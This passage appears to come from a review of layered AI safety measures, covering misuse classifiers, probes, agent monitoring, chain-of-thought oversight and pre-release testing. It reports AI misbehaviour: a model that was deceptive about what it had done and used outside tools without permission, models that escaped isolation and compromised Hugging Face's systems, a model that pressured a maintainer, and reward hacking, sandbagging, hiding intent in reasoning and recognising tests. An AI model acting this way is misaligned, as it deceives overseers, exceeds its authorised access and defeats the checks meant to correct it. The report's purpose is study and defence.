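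The cascade costs 43% of what it would cost to run the second check on everything, and the first check accounts for 77% of the bill. Halving the escalation rate would save only about 12%, so a cheaper first check is the better place to economise. In the final system, Anthropic used a probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic:

C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of the first cascade's cost, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. A developer could double the probe's escalation rate to reduce its misses, and the cost would still be only about a quarter of the first cascade's.

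The formula fits the first cascade less well. That system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier before it, but using its updated, better optimised second check alone would have cut the cost by a factor of 3. The cascade therefore cut the cost by a further factor of about 1.8, whereas the formula predicts 2.3. The published inputs are rounded and flagged conversations may be longer than average, which could explain the difference.

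Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk discoveries per 1,000 red-teaming attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first check | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

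The costs in the table are relative to the earlier safeguard, not to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. This roughly agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the earlier safeguard's 23.7% is about 0.8%. The discovery rates are less certain, because the last one rests on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts.

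Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that the team found for its own version of the older design. The 0.38% came from a small sample in 2025 and counted the increase over an unprotected model, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new system also refused slightly more than either of the two before it, so its clearest advantage is cost.

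### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Besides saving money, the probe appears to make errors that are more independent of a separate classifier's than another classifier's errors would be. Cunningham and colleagues drew this conclusion after comparing how their detectors ranked about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although the probe had learned from the same training conversations, with labels from another Anthropic classifier.

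This fits Yang's finding that fixed rules and an AI judge overlapped much less than two AI judges did. Anthropic's explanation is that attackers can change a text more easily than they can manipulate the model's internal activity. That is plausible, but a comparison of rankings cannot confirm it. The rank correlation also cannot serve as r in the formula for the joint miss rate, because it compares the order of the scores rather than the misses.

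The team then combined detectors by taking a weighted average of their scores, and set each combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe and a small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone. Combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair took more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and small classifier.

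The final system uses this kind of average for every conversation that the probe passes on:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0, and the probe gives 3 while the classifier gives −1. The final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2, so the system refuses. If a refusal required both detectors to agree, the system would have allowed the conversation because of the classifier's score. Averaging lets strong evidence from one detector outweigh mild doubt from the other, which neither simple rule (either may block, or both must agree) can do.

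In a cascade, the second check runs only on conversations the first one flags, so it cannot correct the first one's misses. Anthropic therefore set the first check to flag liberally, and it escalated about 110 conversations for each one the system refused. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but the second check can clear many of these. A gap in the rules used to train both detectors would still cause both to miss the same requests, which is a common-cause failure.

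### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar design for a harder problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look almost the same as requests from someone defending a network. The two designs also differ, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research. Google's probe reads a single processing stage in the middle of the model, while Anthropic's reads all of them, and Google checks only what users send, not what the model answers.

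Google's cascade has two thresholds. Requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold go through, and the system immediately flags those above the upper one. Only requests in between go to a language model for a second check. Anthropic's system, by contrast, cannot refuse anything without the second check. Since very few requests are clearly harmful, most of Google's saving must come from requests that the probe clears immediately.

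A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also report that passing about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone. Under the cost formula, escalating 8% of requests should cost about one-twelfth as much as using the language model for all of them, so the two results may come from different settings, or the escalated requests may have been shorter than average. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

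Very long inputs defeated the simpler probes. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several large collections of program code. A probe that averages its scores over the whole input will hardly register a harmful request of 100 tokens among 900,000, because the request contributes only about 0.01% of the average. The researchers tried several ways to solve this:

| Type of probe | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long inputs |
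|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting, trained on short inputs | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighting, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring short passage | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of many single-token maximums | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The probe in the last row missed no harmful inputs but was useless because it flagged four out of five harmless ones. Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team preferred the probe in the fourth row, which moves a short window through the input, scores the text at each position, and keeps the highest score. It performed almost as well on long inputs without being trained on any.

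Better probes did not solve the problem of adaptive attackers. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those another AI model had reworked to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, respectively. The weights contributed to the probe's misses by heavily penalising false alarms on ordinary requests, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

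Google has since drawn on this work to put probes against cyberattacks into production for Gemini. Other layers are still needed to deal with persistent attackers.

### Newer systems

By late 2026, probes had spread well beyond these two companies. SecurityWeek reported that the probes in OpenAI's internal monitoring check every token and pass anything unusual to automated investigators.

The Reflection AI probe whose running cost Alfano and colleagues measured bases its score on information carried forward from earlier messages as well as on the latest token. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions of agent work, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that received the same policy as a prompt. Both had thresholds that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions in a separate validation set. Some of the probe's lead probably comes from the labels,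 because the same automated procedure labelled both the training and the test passages. The probe learned from more than a million of that procedure's labels, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy.

On isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe at low false alarm rates. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58% and flagged 0.13%. A service with few harmful requests might prefer Kimi K3, because the probe's extra detections come with about fifteen times as many false alarms. In ordinary coding sessions, the probe's false alarm rate at the looser setting was only 0.56%, far below the 5% rate used to choose that setting. A false alarm rate, like a miss rate, therefore applies only to the kind of traffic it was measured on.

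Anthropic both tightened and loosened the safeguards on its Fable models during 2026. In July it added a classifier to Fable 5 after the discovery of a way to bypass the model's safeguards prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. This result doesn't show how often the classifier would miss new techniques. In August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers would still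 block some harmless requests. They nevertheless raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had its models assess their own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking the model whether the conversation involved a harmful request (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The model replies with the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. Like a probe, the assessment takes little extra compute because it reuses the model's processing of the conversation. The model only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens. But the assessment comes after the answer, so it can't block the answer and can only help investigators find misuse.

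At a false alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison leaves out harmful conversations that the stronger classifier also missed, so the remaining 22% is not a true miss rate. Self-assessment is also open to common-cause failure, since a model that failed to recognise a harmful request when answering it may fail again when reviewing it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

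## Watching AI agents while they work

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task. It runs commands, edits files, reads the results and chooses its next step. Any harm from a chatbot is in its answer, but harm from an agent usually comes from an action, such as deleting a database, that its final message to the user may not mention.

Each step in a harmful sequence may also look harmless. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers reads a file of passwords and, an hour later, uploads a log to an outside address. Its job requires both steps, but together they leak the passwords if the log contains them. A classifier that scores each step separately would probably pass both.

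Long sessions make this worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured.

False alarms accumulate too. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of n steps is

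1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand. False alarms at a rate that would be tolerable for a chatbot would therefore interrupt most long agent sessions, which is another reason to judge the session as a whole.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

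A monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for every verdict. In *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of coding agents, a language model took about 0.7 seconds to judge a step together with the five before it. Over a thousand steps, that adds about twelve minutes. A false alarm causes a longer delay, because the agent stops until somebody lets it continue.

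A review after the session doesn't slow the agent down, and the reviewer can see how everything turned out, but any harm has already happened. Felicia and colleagues mention a coding assistant that wiped a start-up's production database in July 2025, during what should have been a routine job. A review half an hour later could only have explained the loss. The same delay might be acceptable if an agent had left a security setting too loose. It therefore makes sense to reserve blocking for irreversible actions.

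Reviewing agents' work afterwards can also be expensive. When the evaluator METR investigated the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, it had to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of the AI analysis at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for work on other evidence. AI reviewers also raise many false alarms. In a study reported in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, they caught about 98% of cheating in agent logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

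A third approach, between these two, is a monitor that follows the session as it runs and can pause it. OpenAI built one after suspending access to its long-running model. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the monitor tracks the direction of the whole session instead of checking only whether the latest action is allowed. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and they caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The engineers had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

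### OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026

Agents that write code inside an AI company need especially close watching because they can access some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards, and in some cases may try to change those safeguards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March that OpenAI had built a system to monitor such agents. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. It checked the agent's tool use and written reasoning for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

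The monitor also sorted its findings by type and severity, according to the website LLMBase. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is weak evidence of a low miss rate, since employees can report only what they notice.

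The monitoring also had a gap in coverage, which mattered more than its miss rate. By July, OpenAI was monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitors in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before that break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting the behaviour involved.

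OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its more powerful Astra-class models, it also requires this in inference workloads (running the model without training it) where the model has tools.

### The system in October 2026

The system OpenAI described in October has four automated layers, followed by people. Layer 0 consists of probes, which read the agent's internal activity.

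Layer 1 is a reviewer based on a language model. The March system consisted entirely of this kind of reviewer, which read the record of a session and assigned a category and a severity, and Layer 1 presumably does something similar. Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which, unlike the reviewer, can look for information beyond the text it receives. In the password example, it could check what the uploaded log contained and whether the monitored agent had done this before. Layer 3 is an automated investigation, the last stage before a person takes over.

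Since August, OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning has automatically paged researchers and security engineers when it flags a model's action as misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes one step every five seconds would take 360 steps in that time. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down severe cases by itself.

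The main change since March is in timing. The March monitor read finished sessions, while the October system is meant to let responders "intervene before incidents escalate". Probes make this affordable. The average cost of checking one session in a cascade with four layers is

C = c₀ + e₀c₁ + e₀e₁c₂ + e₀e₁e₂c₃

where c₀ to c₃ are the costs of the layers, and e₀ to e₂ are the escalation rates of the first three. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer passes on 10% of what it receives. Of a million sessions, 100,000 would reach the reviewer, 10,000 the investigative agent and 1,000 the full investigation. Even if an investigation cost a thousand times as much as a review, all the investigations together would cost only ten times as much as all the reviews.

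The saving carries a risk that the March system did not have. In that system, a capable model read every session it covered, whereas a pure cascade drops any session that Layer 0 does not flag. Later layers can also miss harmful sessions. If each of the four layers independently recognised 95% of the harmful sessions that reached it, only 81% of all harmful sessions would reach a person. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which could reveal cases that the probes miss.

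### What cheap rules save

StepShield shows how badly a cascade can fail when its first check is poor. Felicia and colleagues collected 127 patterns of real security incidents, such as data theft and hidden backdoors, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write sessions based on them. In each rogue session, the agent starts on a legitimate task and then, at a labelled step, does something unauthorised. Researchers can use the label to measure whether a monitor raises its alarm in time for somebody to act, which the benchmark defines as no more than three steps after the violation.

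They compared 847 fixed rules, which look for suspicious patterns in code, with GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model that judged every step. They also tested a cascade in which the rules settled the cases they were confident about, whether harmless or harmful, and passed the rest to the model. The error rates come from 108 rogue sessions and 108 clean ones based on incidents that the team had not used to develop the monitors:

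| Monitor | Rogue sessions missed | Clean sessions flagged | Rogue sessions caught in time | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 13.9% | 77.8% | 20% | $0 |
| Model alone | 4.6% | 5.6% | 85% | $0.30 |
| Cascade | 24.1% | 44.4% | 30% | $0.08 |

The rules settled 74.2% of steps and escalated the other 25.8% to the model, so the cascade cost 74.2% less than running the model on every step. The saving barely changed when the researchers varied the share of rogue sessions from 1% to 20%, because most escalations came from ordinary code that was ambiguous under the rules.

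The cascade saved 22 cents per thousand steps, but it missed five times as many rogue sessions as the model alone and flagged eight times as many clean ones. It also missed more rogue sessions than the rules alone, probably because the model could overrule the rules' low-confidence alarms, including some correct ones, but was never given the steps that the rules had cleared with high confidence. The model also could not correct the rules' high-confidence false alarms. The rules' timing was no better than chance, and on average they raised the alarm five steps before the agent had done anything wrong.

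A cheap filter makes more sense when the judge is expensive. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per thousand steps, so a developer checking millions of steps a day would have good reason to put a filter in front of it. Anthropic's results with chat suggest using a probe as the filter, set to escalate liberally and unable to refuse anything by itself.

The benchmark is good for comparing when different monitors react, but its error rates are a poor guide to live systems. Its sessions are short (3 to 20 steps), cover only coding, and look tidier than real logs. On a larger set of 1,278 sessions, the share of detected violations that the model caught in time fell from 71% in the shortest sessions to 47% in the longest, and even the longest were far shorter than many real sessions.

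On that larger set, the model wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean sessions and the rules 18.6%, whereas in the table the model had the lower rate. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to clean sessions built from the same templates as the rules, which made them easy for the rules and hard for the model. Even so, the model's false alarm rate can rise from 5.6% to 36.4% with a change of test set, which makes it an unreliable basis for planning staffing.

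Rogue sessions were also common in the benchmark, at 8.1% of the main test set. At that rate, about 60% of the model's alarms would be correct. If only one session in a thousand were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Most current agents write out their reasoning, often called the chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it. This helps because the same action can have different purposes. An agent that deletes a log may be freeing disk space or removing evidence of a mistake, and its reasoning may reveal which, sometimes before it has done anything.

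This layer works only while the text reflects what drives the agent's behaviour, and developers can break that link through training. A model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent.

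That result matters for layered oversight because training a model to behave well and monitoring its reasoning are less separate than they look. A misplaced training penalty weakens the monitoring while seeming to improve the model's behaviour. The developer also loses the evidence that would have revealed the problem, unless another monitor checks the model's actions.

Keeping such penalties out of training has drawbacks too, because the developer has to leave some undesirable reasoning in place and accept that its reports may contain more visible misbehaviour than a competitor's. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it regarded visible misbehaviour as partly good news. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and OpenAI detected this and shared its findings. METR credited the company's internal monitoring and its decision not to train against the chain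 of thought, and took the result as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That inference is reasonable if those tendencies would leave similar traces, but a model that had learned to hide them would leave fewer.

Written reasoning can omit important information even without a misplaced penalty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description captured more of the activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test but did not write that it was doing so. The method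 does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings in other ways.

New designs may also move more of the reasoning out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the usual sequential thinking. A monitor that reads only text would then cover less of the work. How much protection is lost depends on what other evidence the agent leaves. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A command to delete a database is evidence whatever the reasoning contains, but the reasoning may be the only clue when an agent quietly does poor work on a task that few people can check.

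### Probes that detect cheating

Probes can check an agent without relying on what it writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies them to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing what the developer wanted. For example, the model might find the answer key or exploit a bug in the program that grades its work.

The researchers started with simple, artificial examples of code and calculated how the model's average internal activity differed between those that involved reward hacking and those that did not. For each number hᵢ in the internal activity,

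wᵢ = average of hᵢ with cheating − average of hᵢ without cheating

The differences can serve as the weights of a simple probe, so that activity resembling the cheating examples gets a high score. To check that the probe detected cheating and not some accident of the examples, Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of being fast in general. Another was about an AI system that hid information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the original code, which suggests that the probe detects something more general than a programming style.

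According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that language models reading the agents' reasoning had missed, and they also worked well on kinds of data they had not been trained on. That makes them a promising complement to a reasoning monitor, since a model that leaves cheating out of its text may still represent it internally. But the two layers are not independent, because a model that did not represent a shortcut as cheating might neither mention it nor trigger the probe.

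The low cost of probes matters because there is so much material to monitor. Goodfire cites a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. Having a second language model read that much material is slow and very expensive.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three leading open models and three common tests it looked at. Its examples range from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests, and much of that is far from sabotage. But if the probe is used as an alarm and at least half of all runs set it off, people cannot investigate each one, and pausing them all would halt the work.

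Such a probe may be more useful for finding faulty tasks. If most runs on one task trigger it, the task may be impossible or its grader easy to fool, and the developer can fix the task before training continues. Goodfire suggests using the probe this way, and also to pause runs while the model is cheating. It is also studying how to prevent models from learning to cheat. If that work used the probe's score as a training penalty, the model could learn to avoid the internal signal while still cheating, which is the same problem that penalising written reasoning can create.

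## Testing models before they are released or used

Unlike monitoring, which covers a model already in use, testing happens while the developer can still decide not to use the model at all. The developer measures what the model can do and how it behaves, compares the results with a threshold, and then releases the model, adds safeguards, delays the release or drops the model. Testing protects people only if the results affect this decision, because otherwise a developer can find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway.

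A bad result means different things in capability tests and alignment tests. A capability test measures what the model could do, such as help somebody break into a well-defended network. A high score means that the model needs stronger safeguards, not that it is faulty. An alignment test measures whether the model behaves as people want, for instance by telling users truthfully what it has done. A poor score means that the model's training, which is one of the safeguards, is not working well enough.

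### What a gate demands

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two thresholds for each of three dangerous abilities. The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

| Ability | "High" threshold | Required at "High" | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
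| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Strong security during development; safeguards against misuse before release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a dangerous agent without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
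| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Strong security during development | Fully automates AI research |

If a model reaches "Critical" in any of the three abilities, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. Cybersecurity has an extra requirement at "High" because a model that can break into computer systems might also get around the containment and monitoring that OpenAI relies on for every other risk.

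OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get as much out of the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and can order a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. A dangerous model that scores low on the automated tests may never get a deep dive, although OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests.

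If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the safeguards against each way the harm could happen and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's policy has a similar pair of reports.

Deciding whether the safeguards are adequate takes judgement, because the framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but attaches no number to that phrase. The engineers in the petrol tank example, by contrast, had a target of one explosion in ten million years. OpenAI's requirements also depend partly on what the least careful company does, because OpenAI allows itself to lower them if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the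 overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. According to this document, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore fall under one and not the other.

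### The first model to reach "Critical"

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that further tests had confirmed that it did. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The April 2025 framework had promised an update before any model reached this level. But according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced the rewrite only on 18 August, after concluding that Astra might already have reached it. The company therefore seems to have worked out much of what "Critical" should require while the first such model was waiting. A gate is weaker when a company sets its terms this late, because the company can choose terms that its model will meet.

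OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists safeguards for Astra that include stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything it does during development and internal use, including its written reasoning. Models of this class must also pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff may use them. For customers, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all work in which Astra uses tools, and it trained the model to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk.

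### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company dropped the release on 28 September over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

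The model OpenAI delayed was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also acted without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Jain also said that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The persistence that made the model worth releasing may therefore also have contributed to its failure.

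Jain explained the decision in public, but under the framework the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed because of its behaviour, which is not the problem the thresholds describe. The framework does include good behaviour as one possible safeguard against a capable model causing harm by itself, so poor alignment results would have undermined that part of the argument for release.

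Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, though Beaumont called the decision a delay. The company turned to improving the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

This is good evidence that a company's own pre-release check can stop a product that already has a launch date, but weaker evidence about how safe a model must be to pass. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. That kind of comparison can detect that a new model is worse, but it would not flag one that was slightly better than a bad predecessor.

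### Rare failures and wrong estimates

A test can include only a tiny share of the situations that a model will meet in use. If a model does something harmful in a share r of tasks, the chance that a test of n similar tasks will show it at least once is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The largest simulation OpenAI has published for Astra has more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. If a model did serious damage once in 100,000 such tasks, a run of 54,000 would have only a 42% chance of including even one case, while ten million tasks in real use would produce about a hundred. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need about 3/r tasks, where r is the failure rate. That is 300,000 tasks in this example, and 30 million for a failure that happens once in ten million tasks.

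These figures depend on the test tasks resembling real ones and on somebody noticing the failures. Customers ask for many things that OpenAI's engineers do not, so the real coverage is probably worse. After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI built new tests from those incidents. These tests help guard against a repeat, but they are based on failures that earlier tests missed.

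Developers can also misjudge what a model can do. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities. An error like this affects other layers, because developers decide how much protection a model needs based on what they believe it can do.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests also assume that a model would act the same way when it isn't being tested. Transformer, a news site about AI, described GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaved well to pass.

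Recognition can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of real tasks, recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those. The test will then show

measured rate = (1 − q) × m

With m at 1% and q at 80%, the measured rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Recognising tests can also distort comparisons between models. In the Codex simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have behaved no better but recognised half of the tests that Sol mistook for real work. The simulation was based on real tasks, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

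A model's written reasoning only partly helps to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI says Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 had already found cases in which a model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one.

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming in a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to, though this doesn't show that it would do so without instruction. Capability gates rely on test scores, so sandbagging could let a dangerous model through. The Preparedness Framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, for assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second option costs more, because some harmless models will then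 need the safeguards meant for dangerous ones.

### Results that go out of date

OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and ways to use a model. The framework calls for a new assessment when OpenAI changes how it offers a model so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example by letting customers train it further. Smaller versions made from a model below the "High" threshold normally need no additional safeguards, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

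A test result may not hold after a model is updated, even a few weeks later. On 3 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the new version was worse at this.

A model's abilities also depend on its tools and access. OpenAI found that Astra met the "Critical" threshold "with the right tools and access". A company that adds a tool after testing a model has, in effect, released an untested system.

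### When the test causes the harm

Testers remove some of a model's protections to find out how dangerous it is, because they can't learn much about how well it could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses every request for one. A model may therefore be both at its most capable and least guarded during testing. In July 2026, two such tests affected systems outside the tests.

One took place at OpenAI, where several models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that the main cause was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards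 to allow full testing of cyber risks.

Monitoring was probably the most important missing layer. Constantin reports that, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had left it off because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails the company uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The isolation therefore had no adequate layer behind it when it failed. The underestimate looks like a common-cause failure, since it may also have made the isolation seem sufficient.

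Accurate testing did not require this. A safeguard that blocks actions or causes refusals will distort a measurement of ability, but one that only observes can usually stay on. A person can read its alerts and stop the test if the model leaves the test environment. The test loses some accuracy if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being watched, but that matters little compared with a break-in at another company.

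eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since tightened its isolated environments, network access and permissions, and paused some training work. Its plan also includes regular automated security tests of its research systems and a central process for responding to incidents. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required. Probes used far less computing than this in the studies by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the figure may include the more computationally demanding checks that follow them.

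The UK AI Security Institute ran the other test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

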